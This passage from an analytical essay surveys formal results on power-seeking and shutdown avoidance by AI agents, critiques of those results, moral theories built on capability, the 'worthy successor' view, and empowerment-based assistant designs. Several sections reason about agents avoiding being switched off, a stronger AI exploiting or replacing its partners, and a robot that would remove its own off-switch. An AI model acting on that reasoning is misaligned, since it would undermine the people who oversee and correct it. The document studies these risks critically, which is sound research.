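Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions $R$, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from $s$ if $R$ were its goal. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state because the agent can no longer influence it. The fraction in front turns the remaining total into an average per step.

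Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A robot that is switched off forever gets only the off state's reward, which averages 0.5. A robot that can choose between two states and stay in either will pick the better one, whose reward averages 2/3. With $n$ states to choose from, the average is $n/(n+1)$.

| States the robot can choose from | One-step empowerment | POWER |
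|---|---|---|
| 1 (switched off) | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.89 |

Each doubling of an agent's options adds one bit of empowerment but less POWER than the doubling before it, because an agent that will choose only one option gains little from a ninth when it already has eight.

These numbers depend on $\mathcal{D}$. If the only possible goal were to be switched off, the off state would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore take any set of rewards and compare all the ways of assigning them to the states. Imagine a robot at a fork. On the left it will be switched off forever, and on the right is a room with two places where it can stay indefinitely. Its only goal is to maximize its long-run average reward. The rewards 0, 1 and 5 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. The off state gets the 5 in two of these,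 so going right is best in the other four. If the room had nine places and all ten rewards differed, switching off would be best in only one case out of ten.

The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the world. If the futures available after the first action include a copy of those available after the second, with some states swapped for others, then the first action is optimal for at least as many reward distributions. The theorem assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and acts optimally, and that the separate parts can be reached only through these two actions. It holds for any discount factor.

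A further theorem assumes less symmetry but applies to agents that maximise long-run average reward. For any given state, most reward functions lead such agents to avoid ending up there when several other states are available. In Pac-Man, being eaten leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leads to thousands of others, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even if they look nothing like the game's real score. By the same reasoning, most reward functions favour avoiding being switched off.

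Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which care enough about the future would also gather resources at other agents' expense. They also give an example in which gaining POWER is a detour for most reward functions. In a footnote to a later version of the paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, they add that reward functions don't always describe what a trained agent wants. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, relaxes the assumption of optimal behaviour and finds similar tendencies in many kinds of decision-maker, provided they are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing their settings can redirect them from one outcome to another.

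The theorems support Omohundro more than Land. Every agent in them keeps its original goal and values options only for what they lead to. Once the robot enters the room, it goes to the better of the two places and stays there forever.

### From useful to dangerous

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that these theorems are far from enough to justify fears of catastrophe. Even if power is useful for most goals, most agents may not pursue it, because agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that does pursue power may also want far less of it than it would need to disempower humanity.

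Thorstad also uses the theorem to challenge the conclusion that AI systems would resist being switched off. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If the room has nine places and Dreamland has 90, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in about 91% of cases. Either engineers can make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all 90 states are much the same. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, which implies that counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. If so, we can't conclude that agents will avoid being switched off just because it is only one state among many.

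His last objection is that redistributing an agent's rewards reveals little about the agent. Somebody who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two values were swapped, but that doesn't mean this person nearly became a robber. Training likewise makes some goals much more likely than others. Thorstad also offers evidence that language models understand more than their literal instructions. He reports asking GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. But a good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about how a more capable agent would behave if such a plan could work.

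J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, finds that an agent would have some tendency to preserve its options, but doubts that this leads to seeking power over people. Disempowering humanity could also remove options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. He also warns against making the claim true by definition. If "power" just means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, everyone has a use for it.

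Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in instrumental convergence. He considers agents that maximise expected utility and whose final goals are unknown, so that each outcome is equally likely to be the one they prefer. If one position offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. Survival usually meets this condition, because a surviving agent can typically still do nothing, as it would if it had not survived.

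But many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half and leaves each of the others at one sixth. An agent that would be happy with any of three outcomes prefers the first position, where it is certain to get one of them, to the second, where its chance is five in six. An agent that would be happy with only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is a half instead of a third. Which position gives more useful power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

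Tarsney thinks this matters less if an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive to nearly every agent. In a world of many competing powers, where seeking more power is risky and uses up resources, instrumental convergence may predict little. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. For example, if friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily go along with anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't give way.

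Tarsney's results cover one kind of self-improvement, in which an agent learns to draw more from the evidence it already has. If this uses no time or resources, it can't leave the agent worse off, because the agent can always ignore what it learns and act as before. But Tarsney assumes the agent is certain its goals will stay the same, so his argument gives Gandhi no reason to take Land's pill, which might change what Gandhi wants.

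## Can moral values be derived from capability or self-development?

Even if every advanced intelligence came to seek more intelligence, people could still ask whether that would be good. Two views in moral philosophy give capability a role in the answer. Perfectionists think that a good life or a good outcome consists in developing certain capacities to a high degree. Constitutivists think that some norms or values follow from what it is to be an agent. If either view is right, a goal defined in terms of capability might have moral content that designers did not have to add.

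### Perfectionism

Many perfectionists simply list what they think is good. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) names knowledge, moral virtue, the appreciation of beauty and the achievement of difficult goals as traditional items. Other perfectionists derive their list from human nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, they often count developing rationality as a good because they think rationality is essential to being human.

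Perfectionists have to say which capacities belong to human nature. The philosopher Thomas Hurka gave a detailed answer in a 1993 book on perfectionism. He rejected the idea that human nature is whatever sets people apart from other species. Only humans light fires and run protection rackets, but hardly anyone thinks that a good life consists in doing either as well as possible. It would also be odd if reasoning stopped being part of the human good because biologists discovered that octopuses reason too.

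Hurka counted a property as part of human nature if nobody could be human without it and nothing could have it without being alive. The second condition excludes properties that people share with stones.

| Property | Only humans have it? | Essential to humans? | Requires life? | Part of human nature for Hurka? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running protection rackets | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Occupying space | No | Yes | No | No |
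| A working body | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning about what to believe and do | As far as we know | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The capacities that pass are those of the body, of theoretical reason (forming well-founded beliefs) and of practical reason (forming aims and carrying them out). Hurka measured the two kinds of reason partly by their reach. A physicist who explains thousands of observations with one law does well on this measure, and so does someone who carries out a plan with hundreds of parts over 20 years.

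One can dispute whether reasoning passes the test. Newborns are human but cannot reason, so a perfectionist has to say that reasoning is essential to the species and not to each member. Hurka also looked to the properties that best explain what people do. But fear and the wish for status also explain much human behaviour, and a philosopher who leaves them out may be relying on a prior view about what is worth developing.

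The test excludes the protection racket, but running one may take years of careful planning, which is a use of practical reason. Hurka rejected the traditional view that developing one's own nature necessarily includes treating others well. On his theory, a gangster can develop his own capacities by running the racket, but the racket is wrong because it damages everyone else's.

Pain is harder to account for in terms of developed capacities. If only those capacities mattered, a town where everyone had a constant but harmless toothache would be as good as the same town without it. Perfectionists can avoid this conclusion because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they can count some experiences as good in themselves, but then they value something besides capacities.

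Hurka defended his theory as philosophers defend most moral theories, by asking whether its principles are attractive and fit our considered judgements about particular cases. He did not claim to deduce what is good from facts about human nature. So the theory describes the good in terms of capability, but the claim that developing capability is good remains a moral premise.

### What acting commits an agent to

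Constitutivists hope to do without such a premise. Enoch (2011), a critic, describes constitutivism in *Shmagency revisited* as a family of views that ground what we ought to do in norms, motives or aims that are part of action and agency themselves. A house that lets in the rain is a bad house because of what a house is, whatever its builder wanted. Constitutivists think actions have standards of this sort too.

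Christine Korsgaard, who takes up ideas from Immanuel Kant, argues roughly as follows:

1. A person who feels an impulse can step back and ask whether to act on it.
2. To act on it after that, the person has to treat something as a reason. Otherwise the impulse merely moves them, as a hiccup would, and they haven't acted.
3. Treating something as a reason means following a principle, because whatever makes it a reason now would also make it one in any relevantly similar case.
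4. Many of these principles come from roles, such as being a teacher or a friend. A person can give up any of these roles but will still be someone who needs reasons in order to act. Korsgaard calls this their humanity.
5. All their other reasons depend on their humanity, so anyone who values anything has to value their own humanity.

The third step rules some things out. Someone who sets out to catch a train but won't leave the house fails by a standard that comes with having that aim. But many awful principles are consistent. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) cites an example that Allan Gibbard raised against Korsgaard, a perfectly coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula who aims to cause as much suffering as possible. This Caligula steps back from his impulses, finds that they fit his principle, and acts. He can value his own power of choice without caring about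 anyone else's.

Petersen nevertheless thinks that an agent can use coherence to improve its final goals. This raises an old puzzle. If an agent changes a final goal for a reason, the reason seems to reveal a deeper goal that was the real one all along, and if it has no reason, the change is arbitrary. Petersen answers that most goals are too vague to act on until the agent has filled in the details. An agent that wants paperclips has to decide whether a clip 20 nanometres long, which could never hold paper, counts as one. It can decide by asking which answer fits best with everything else it believes and wants, and this standard of fit isn't a further goal.

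Petersen adds that a coherent agent has to get along with its own future selves. Sharon Street's character Hortense, based on an example of Derek Parfit's, doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. She books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic, although she knows that she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel. To carry out her plan, she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that she is hardly a single agent. He expects a superintelligence that seeks coherence in its reasoning to hold other beliefs that, together with this coherence, would make it behave ethically. But coherence over time isn't enough to make an agent ethical, since Caligula's aims may also stay the same from day to day.

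### Overcoming resistance as a standard

Constitutivists need an account of action that is modest enough for most people to accept and rich enough for something to follow from it. Katsafanas (2013), in *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, thinks that earlier versions failed to manage both, and builds a new one on Nietzsche's psychology. He thinks that reflective action has two built-in aims. One is that the agent should approve of the action and would go on approving of it after learning more about their own motives. The other is power, in a special sense. To will power is to keep looking for resistance to overcome in the pursuit of some end. The argument for this second aim runs roughly like this:

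1. Drives, such as curiosity or aggression, motivate all human action.
2. A drive doesn't come to rest when it gets a particular object. It seeks activity of a certain kind, and the object mainly provides an occasion for it.
3. Activity of this kind consists in dealing with obstacles, so someone who seeks the activity also seeks the obstacles.
4. Every action therefore aims at meeting and overcoming resistance, along with whatever else it aims at.
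5. An aim gives an agent a reason to fulfil it and a standard for judging success.
6. Everyone who acts therefore has some reason to meet and overcome resistance, and to question values that conflict with doing so.

Mountaineering fits this description well. A climber wants to reach the summit by a route that is hard enough, whereas someone who only wanted to be there would take the cable car if there was one. Most actions fit it less well. People take the lift, buy sliced bread and hire someone to do their taxes, and they seem to want less resistance. Katsafanas can say that the aim is present but that other aims, such as saving time, outweigh it. But then almost any behaviour would be compatible with the theory. It may be simpler to suppose that people have ordinary desires, some of which are for a challenge.

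*Normativity and the Will to Power*, by Andrew Huddleston, examines whether actions have such an aim and what would follow for ethics if they did. If the first four steps are correct, a burglar who chooses the best safe in the city over an unlocked window does better by this standard, and so does a tyrant who prefers brave opponents to timid ones. The standard gives them at most one reason among others, but that reason favors acting wrongly.

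Power in this sense is also quite different from empowerment. Someone with a master key to every room in a building has many options but meets no resistance, so by Katsafanas's standard, that person might have reason not to use the key.

### Why be an agent?

In 2006 Enoch raised an objection to every constitutivist theory. He described a "shmagent", a being very much like an agent but without the aim that constitutivists say all agents have. If Korsgaard tells a shmagent that its movements don't count as actions unless it follows certain principles, it can reply that it doesn't care whether they count as actions. It needs a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, but the theory was supposed to explain where reasons come from.

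Trying to checkmate the king, for example, is part of playing chess, so someone who moves the pieces to make pretty patterns is playing something else, which we could call "shmess". But the fact that they aren't playing chess gives them no reason to stop. Checkmate can matter to them only if they have a reason to play chess.

Some constitutivists reply that agency, unlike chess, is a game that nobody can leave. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, and so is an agent. But being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to try to win it. Someone forced to play chess every day for the rest of their life still might not see why it matters who wins.

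*The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides have overestimated Enoch's objection because they are wrong about where the norm's authority comes from. Some constitutivists say it comes from the fact that agency is inescapable. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen (2018) argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they have no reason to be agents. Parenthood seems to work like this. A father has strong reasons to feed his child whether or not he had any reason to become a father.

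Paakkunainen's reply seems right as far as it goes, and it makes Enoch's objection less decisive than it first appears. But we believe that fathers have reasons to feed their children partly because a hungry child matters. The reply shows that the nature of agency could be a source of reasons, but a constitutivist still has to explain why the aims that come with agency actually give us reasons. Even a complete answer to Enoch would leave the problem of Caligula, who is content to be an agent.

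### From my capability to yours

Suppose one of these arguments shows that every agent has to value their own ability to act. Ann then has to value her own ability, and Ben his. The two may conflict, as they did for the power-seekers in Mijic's debate with Yudkowsky, and nothing so far gives Ann a reason to care about Ben's. To derive morality from capability, a philosopher has to show why people who must value their own capability also have reason to care about other people's.

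A norm of overcoming resistance could apply to every agent and still leave each free to treat the others as obstacles. As *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism* explains, Katsafanas calls a norm universal if it applies to all agents, and authoritative if it applies to them whatever their particular preferences, goals and characters. In chess, the norm "Try to checkmate your opponent" applies to both players but gives neither a reason to help the other.

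Korsgaard argues that someone who has to value their own humanity has to value everyone else's too, because reasons are public. She thinks that reasons, like the meanings of words, cannot belong to only one person. If a stranger shouts that you are standing on her foot, you hear a reason to move, not just a fact about her state of mind. But understanding another person's reason seems different from sharing it. At an auction, you may understand why a rival wants a painting without having any reason to let her have it.

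In 1978, Alan Gewirth tried to derive moral rights from what agents need. Anyone who wants to achieve anything needs freedom and basic well-being, so, he argued, every agent has to claim a right to both. Since agents can base this claim only on being agents, consistency requires them to grant the same right to all other agents. The appeal to consistency is sound, but the step from needing something to having a right to it is doubtful. A chess player may need her opponent to overlook a trap, but she doesn't think he has a duty to do so.

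Perfectionists can take other people into account from the start, and what they recommend depends on how they do so. Suppose a violinist has one free afternoon. She can practise, which would raise her own skill from 20 to 22, or teach two beginners, which would raise each of them from 5 to 8. If everyone should develop their own capacities, she should practise. On Hurka's theory, each person should promote the development of all, so she should teach, for a total gain of 6 instead of 2. On one reading of Nietzsche, only the greatest achievements count, so she should practise, because 22 is higher than anything the beginners will reach. All three views value the same capacity but differ on whose development matters to whom, and the value of violin-playing doesn't settle that.

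### Cooperation between unequals

A more practical argument is that other people's capabilities matter to an agent because it needs their help. Waser argues that an intelligence with enough foresight will see that ignoring everyone else works only briefly, until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches".

The theory of repeated games gives the argument a precise form. Suppose two parties trade at every step, and each gains $R = 3$ from a fair exchange. One of them can instead grab everything, which brings $T = 5$ once. Cooperation then ends, and the grabber gets only $P = 1$ at every later step. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, fair trade is at least as good as grabbing when

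$$\gamma \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P},$$

which is 0.5 here. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trading forever is worth 30 and grabbing is worth 14. Between these two, patience and self-interest are enough.

Now suppose one party is so strong that losing its partner hardly matters. After it has grabbed everything, it replaces the partner with machines that bring in 4 at every step. Grabbing is then worth 41, while fair trade is still worth 30. The threshold for $\gamma$ rises to 2, which $\gamma$ can't reach because it cannot exceed 1. Looking further ahead makes things worse for the weaker party, because the longer the stronger one plans for, the more it gains from the machines. If the stronger party can instead force its partner to hand over 5 at every step, it gets 50.

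Philosophers recognized long before AI that cooperation for mutual advantage depends on roughly equal power. Thomas Hobbes based his argument for peace on people's rough equality, since even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or with help. David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist anything we did. He thought that common humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice, because justice exists for mutual advantage. Hume could appeal to human sympathy, but an agent that cooperates only because cooperation is useful to it has no such feeling.

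Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman made the same objection to Waser in 2010, asking what would happen if an AI was too powerful for people to threaten. Waser answers that many diverse minds do better than one enormous mind, so even an AI that nobody can threaten will do better in the end by being sociable. This gives the AI a reason to keep diverse partners, but not to keep any particular ones or to treat them fairly, and a powerful AI might prefer partners it had designed itself.

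Waser concedes that an AI with badly designed motives could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. He says people are restrained mostly by their moral sense, and he wants artificial minds to have moral emotions that they can't remove. One of these would be a wish never to be without equals. This is a sensible safeguard, because the argument from cooperation works best among equals. But Waser would have to build these emotions in, so he doesn't derive them from the AI's interest in its own capabilities.

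### What people are owed

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum also put capability at the centre of ethics, but they begin with what people owe one another. Sen introduced the idea in a 1979 lecture on what egalitarians should want to equalise. He proposed judging equality by what people can actually do and be. Money is a poor measure because someone who uses a wheelchair may need far more of it than others to get around a city, and so is happiness, because people in terrible conditions often learn to be content with little.

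Amartya Sen uses the term "functionings" for the things a person does or is, such as being well fed or taking part in public life. A person's capability is the range of combinations of functionings open to them. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally undernourished, but only the person fasting could eat, a difference that a record of what each has eaten would not show.

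So far this sounds like empowerment, and the comparison shows where the moral judgement comes in. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu looked for a way to rank sets of options by how much freedom of choice they offer. They assumed three things:

- All sets with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them ranks higher.

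"On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice" (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) sets three conditions for ranking sets of options by the freedom they offer. All sets with a single option rank equally, a set of two options ranks above either option alone, and adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank against each other. The paper proves that only one ranking of finite sets satisfies all three conditions, and it ranks sets by the number of options they contain. In a world without randomness, empowerment gives the same ranking when the options are the outcomes an agent can reach.

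Sen rejected measuring freedom by counting options. A choice between three things you find dreadful gives you less freedom than a choice between three you find excellent, although both measure 1.58 bits. The counting goes wrong at the first condition, which treats all sets with one option as equal. Few people would say that someone who can only stay in prison is as free as someone who can only go home. To tell the two apart, somebody has to judge what the options are worth to the person who has them.

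Sen leaves the choice and weighting of capabilities to public discussion, and thinks the answer may differ between societies and purposes. Nussbaum lists ten, including bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's environment. She argues that a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold in each, and that it cannot make up for a lack of bodily safety with extra schooling. She includes capabilities she judges worth protecting rather than deriving the list from human nature, so she leaves out the human capacity for cruelty.

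Critics object that Nussbaum decides too much for other people, and that Sen's approach is too unspecific to be of practical use. Both Nussbaum and Sen accept that selecting capabilities is an ethical task, and anyone who models an AI's objective on Sen's idea takes on the same task. Neither thinker has to explain why someone who values their own capabilities should also value other people's, because both already assume that other people's capabilities matter. Nussbaum, for instance, starts from the equal dignity of persons.

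### A worthy successor

By contrast, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella values the growth of capability in whatever being has it. He argues that the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. Sutner, in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, quotes his definition of this successor as an entity that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently) moral value". Like Land, Faggella welcomes a future that belongs to machines, but he makes a moral case for it. He thinks people will probably fade out soon after human-level AI arrives anyway, so they should try to make sure that what follows them is worth having.

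The history of life makes this view attractive. Goods such as love and the enjoyment of music appeared only as living things gained powers that bacteria lack, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans were the high point of that process. Faggella argues that "potentia", roughly all the powers that help a being survive and act, should keep growing. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he told a symposium in New York in September 2025, attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, not to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes".

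Faggella has a point that moral value shouldn't depend on chromosomes, since the DNA of intelligent aliens would be a poor reason to ignore their suffering. But his definition moves from capability to moral value with only the word "subsequently", and that step needs an argument. A machine that turned a galaxy into paperclips would have enormous powers of survival and action. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* points out that such a machine would study physics to reach its goal, but it might have no use for art or music, and it might not be conscious.

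Faggella can answer that a worthy successor must be conscious. In New York he compared consciousness to a flame that humanity carries for now and that AI might carry much further. Requiring consciousness makes his view more plausible, but it also changes what he is valuing. If experience is what matters, greater powers are good because they spread or enrich it, and a weaker being with a better life could be worth more than a stronger one. He would also have to say which experiences are good, since a powerful successor could spread misery as easily as bliss. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a critic who used to hold a similar view, takes "potentia" to mean something like "the spark of life". As long as readers can understand the word so differently, it is hard to use it to decide what to build.

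Greater capacities might still give a being higher moral standing. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes several ways this could happen. If standing depends on pleasure and pain, a machine capable of vastly more happiness than a person might matter vastly more. If it depends on rationality, a being with far superior reason might stand above us as some people think we stand above dogs. On either view, only particular capacities matter, and these don't include being hard to destroy.

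Higher moral standing would also not be enough by itself to justify replacing people. If all that matters is the total amount of value, people might have to make room for a being that produced more of it. But if people have claims of their own, they keep them even when someone better comes along. For example, a brilliant surgeon has no right to move into her neighbour's house just because she would do more good there.

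Vox's own objection is that value is always value *to* someone, and that human beings are valuable to themselves. This explains why people needn't apologise for wanting to survive, but it doesn't refute Faggella, since a successor would also be valuable to itself, and most people think they have some duties to beings unlike them. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by Jan Kulveit, looks instead at why such ideas spread. People who fear that AI will replace humanity may find it comforting to believe that humanity was not worth much, and Kulveit quotes Faggella's remark that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. The belief could still be true, but its comfort is a reason to check the arguments carefully.

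In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value because people are sentient, conscious and rational, and that we should protect it from extinction. They would consider an artificial successor only if a disaster, such as an incurable virus, threatened to end humanity. Its purpose would be to preserve what was valuable about people and pass it on, rather than to improve on them. A far more powerful being that kept none of what was valuable would not qualify.

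## Can an AI be built to increase people's capabilities instead of its own?

Sen and Nussbaum assume that other people's capabilities matter, and a designer who agrees can build that assumption into a robot. Empowerment measures the largest influence an agent's actions could have on what it later observes. The designer can calculate it using a person's actions and observations instead of the robot's. The robot then chooses actions so that the person can bring about more, without having to be told what the person wants.

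### A replacement for Asimov's laws

In 1942 the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, doubt that a robot could follow laws written in words, since even lawyers argue about what counts as "harm". They propose three quantities that a robot could calculate instead.

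| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors | What it should secure | Nearest law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | The person stays safe and unobstructed | First |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | The robot stays within reach and responds reliably | Second |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | The robot stays in working order | Third |

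Injury and death reduce what a person can do, so a robot that maximises human empowerment has a reason to prevent them. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but doesn't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, if the person is close enough to walk past the beam. When the robot is right next to the person, it gets in the way and lowers the person's empowerment. When the robot is far away, its position makes no difference, so human empowerment alone gives it no reason to come back.

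Transfer empowerment provides that reason, because it measures how much the person's actions affect what the robot senses. If a person can step left, step right or stand still, and the robot copies each move, the transfer empowerment is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. A robot that always steps in the opposite direction scores the same, because the formula only requires a consistent, distinct response to each move. Salge and Polani expect people to learn how a robot responds and use their own movements as gestures to steer it. They acknowledge that this is still far from obeying a spoken order.

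Robot empowerment can conflict with the other two. In another of their simulations, a safety mechanism shuts the robot down whenever a person comes close. This lowers the robot's own empowerment near people, which gives it a reason to keep away. Transfer empowerment, however, is slightly higher in a ring at the edge of the shutdown range, where the person can stop the robot by taking a step. The two measures conflict here because the person and the robot cannot both fully control the robot's position.

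A strict order of priority, as in Asimov's laws, would not settle such conflicts well, because almost every action slightly changes human empowerment and the other two quantities would almost never affect the choice. A weighted sum avoids this, but someone has to choose the weights. Salge had earlier helped to design a companion for a dungeon game that used such a sum. When enemies threatened both the companion and the player, the companion first saved itself, letting the player lose a little health, and then killed the enemies. Salge and Polani point out that the player may well prefer this to losing the companion. They conjecture that maximizing human empowerment over a long enough horizon would by itself produce the other two aims, since a broken robot can't help anyone.

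If they are right, a robot could resist being switched off in order to preserve a person's empowerment. Suppose the robot can produce any of 16 results on request, which gives the person 4 bits of empowerment. A working off-switch adds a seventeenth result and raises this to 4.09 bits, so the robot has a slight reason to leave the switch alone. But if there is a one in twenty chance that somebody knocks the switch and turns the robot off before the person can use it, the person has only 3.81 bits with the switch and 4 without it, so the robot has a reason to remove the switch.

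The proposal also requires the robot to recognise people and to know what they can do and perceive. A robot that plans only a short time ahead might stop a bullet or catch someone before they fall into a pit, but it would oppose an environmental law that restricts people now and benefits them decades later. Salge and Polani intend their three quantities to guide a robot alongside its main task, not to be a complete ethics for robots.

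### Helping without guessing the goal

Most assistive systems watch what a person does, infer their goal and help them reach it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared this approach with an assistant that tries only to increase the person's empowerment. They put a simulated person in the middle of a grid, with a block on each side that was too heavy for the person to move. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see which cell the person wanted to reach.

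| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Inferring the goal works best when there are few candidates and the true goal is one of them. In other cases, the assistant that inferred the goal sometimes pushed a block onto it. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither made further progress. The empowerment assistant always got the person to the goal, but it took longer.

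Du and colleagues also tested the idea with 20 real people playing *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could replace commands that it judged much worse than the alternatives. It knew the player's last 20 commands but not where the flags were. Its reward was

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + c\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}},$$

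where the constant $c$ sets the weight of empowerment. Since exact empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, the program simulated ten random flights from the craft's current state and measured how widely their end points varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot, compared with 17% with one that had no empowerment bonus. They also reported that it made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control higher on average, at 4.7 points out of 7 instead of 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

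The player and the copilot steer the same craft, so the bonus measures how controllable the craft is, no matter who is controlling it. When $c$ was too large, the copilot tended to override the player, who wanted to land, and hover instead, because a craft in the air can still go in many directions and a landed one can't.

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) wanted a helper that could learn from observation, without a simulator for trying out the options of the agent it helps, called the leader. They reward the helper according to how much "choice" the leader has, measured as the number of states the leader can reach in $n$ steps, the entropy of its state after $n$ steps, or the entropy of its next action.

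In one test, the helper had to stand on a switch to hold a door open so that the leader could get to an apple. It learned to do this if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the leader's later choices. In a second test, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the helper only had to stay out of the way. It did so if it looked far enough ahead and gave later choices enough weight. When it looked only a short way ahead, it could block the entrance, because the leader would have had fewer choices inside the corridor.

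Franzmeyer and colleagues then moved to more complex games. In one, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper did about as well as one rewarded for the apples. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. This may be because the leader's choice changes at every step, while the leader is only occasionally penalized for getting caught.

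For these games, the researchers used the entropy of the leader's next action, which goes down when the leader has a clear preference. If the leader picks the better of two apples 90% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits. A helper that damages the better apple until both are equally good raises the entropy to 1 bit and leaves the leader worse off.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use effective empowerment, the influence that people's actions have under the policy they actually follow. Their assistant therefore gains nothing by opening up options that the person never uses. As in the EELMA method, its reward comes from comparing predictions made with and without the person's action. The researchers proved that

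$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the person's effective empowerment added up over time, $\mathcal{J}$ is the average reward the person collects, $e$ is about 2.72, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses better actions over worse ones. If an assistant quadruples $\mathcal{E}$, the theorem's guaranteed minimum for $\mathcal{J}$ doubles. The theorem applies to long horizons and assumes that the person can eventually reach every state and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The assumption about goals matters because someone who only wants to be at home gains little from an assistant that helps them reach the rest of the city.

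Myers and colleagues tested the assistant in the cooking game *Overcooked*, where it passed ingredients and dishes to a simulated person. They measured the rewards the pair earned in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Method of Du and colleagues | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
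| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, an assistant that tried to infer what the person wanted did much worse than one that acted at random. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the empowerment assistant let the person decide which dish to work on. It waited until the person had put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. The people in these experiments were simulated, and real people may behave less predictably.

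### An assistant that stops at the decision

A coding assistant often suggests a long block of code that begins well and then rests on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train a language model to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. Their method, Empower, works as follows:

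1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model read the code before the cut and estimate the probability of each token that follows (a token is a word, a symbol or part of a word).
3. Find the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write exactly that continuation and then stop.

If the tokens before the cut are $\ell_{1:n}$ and the model's probability is $\hat\pi$, the length of the continuation is

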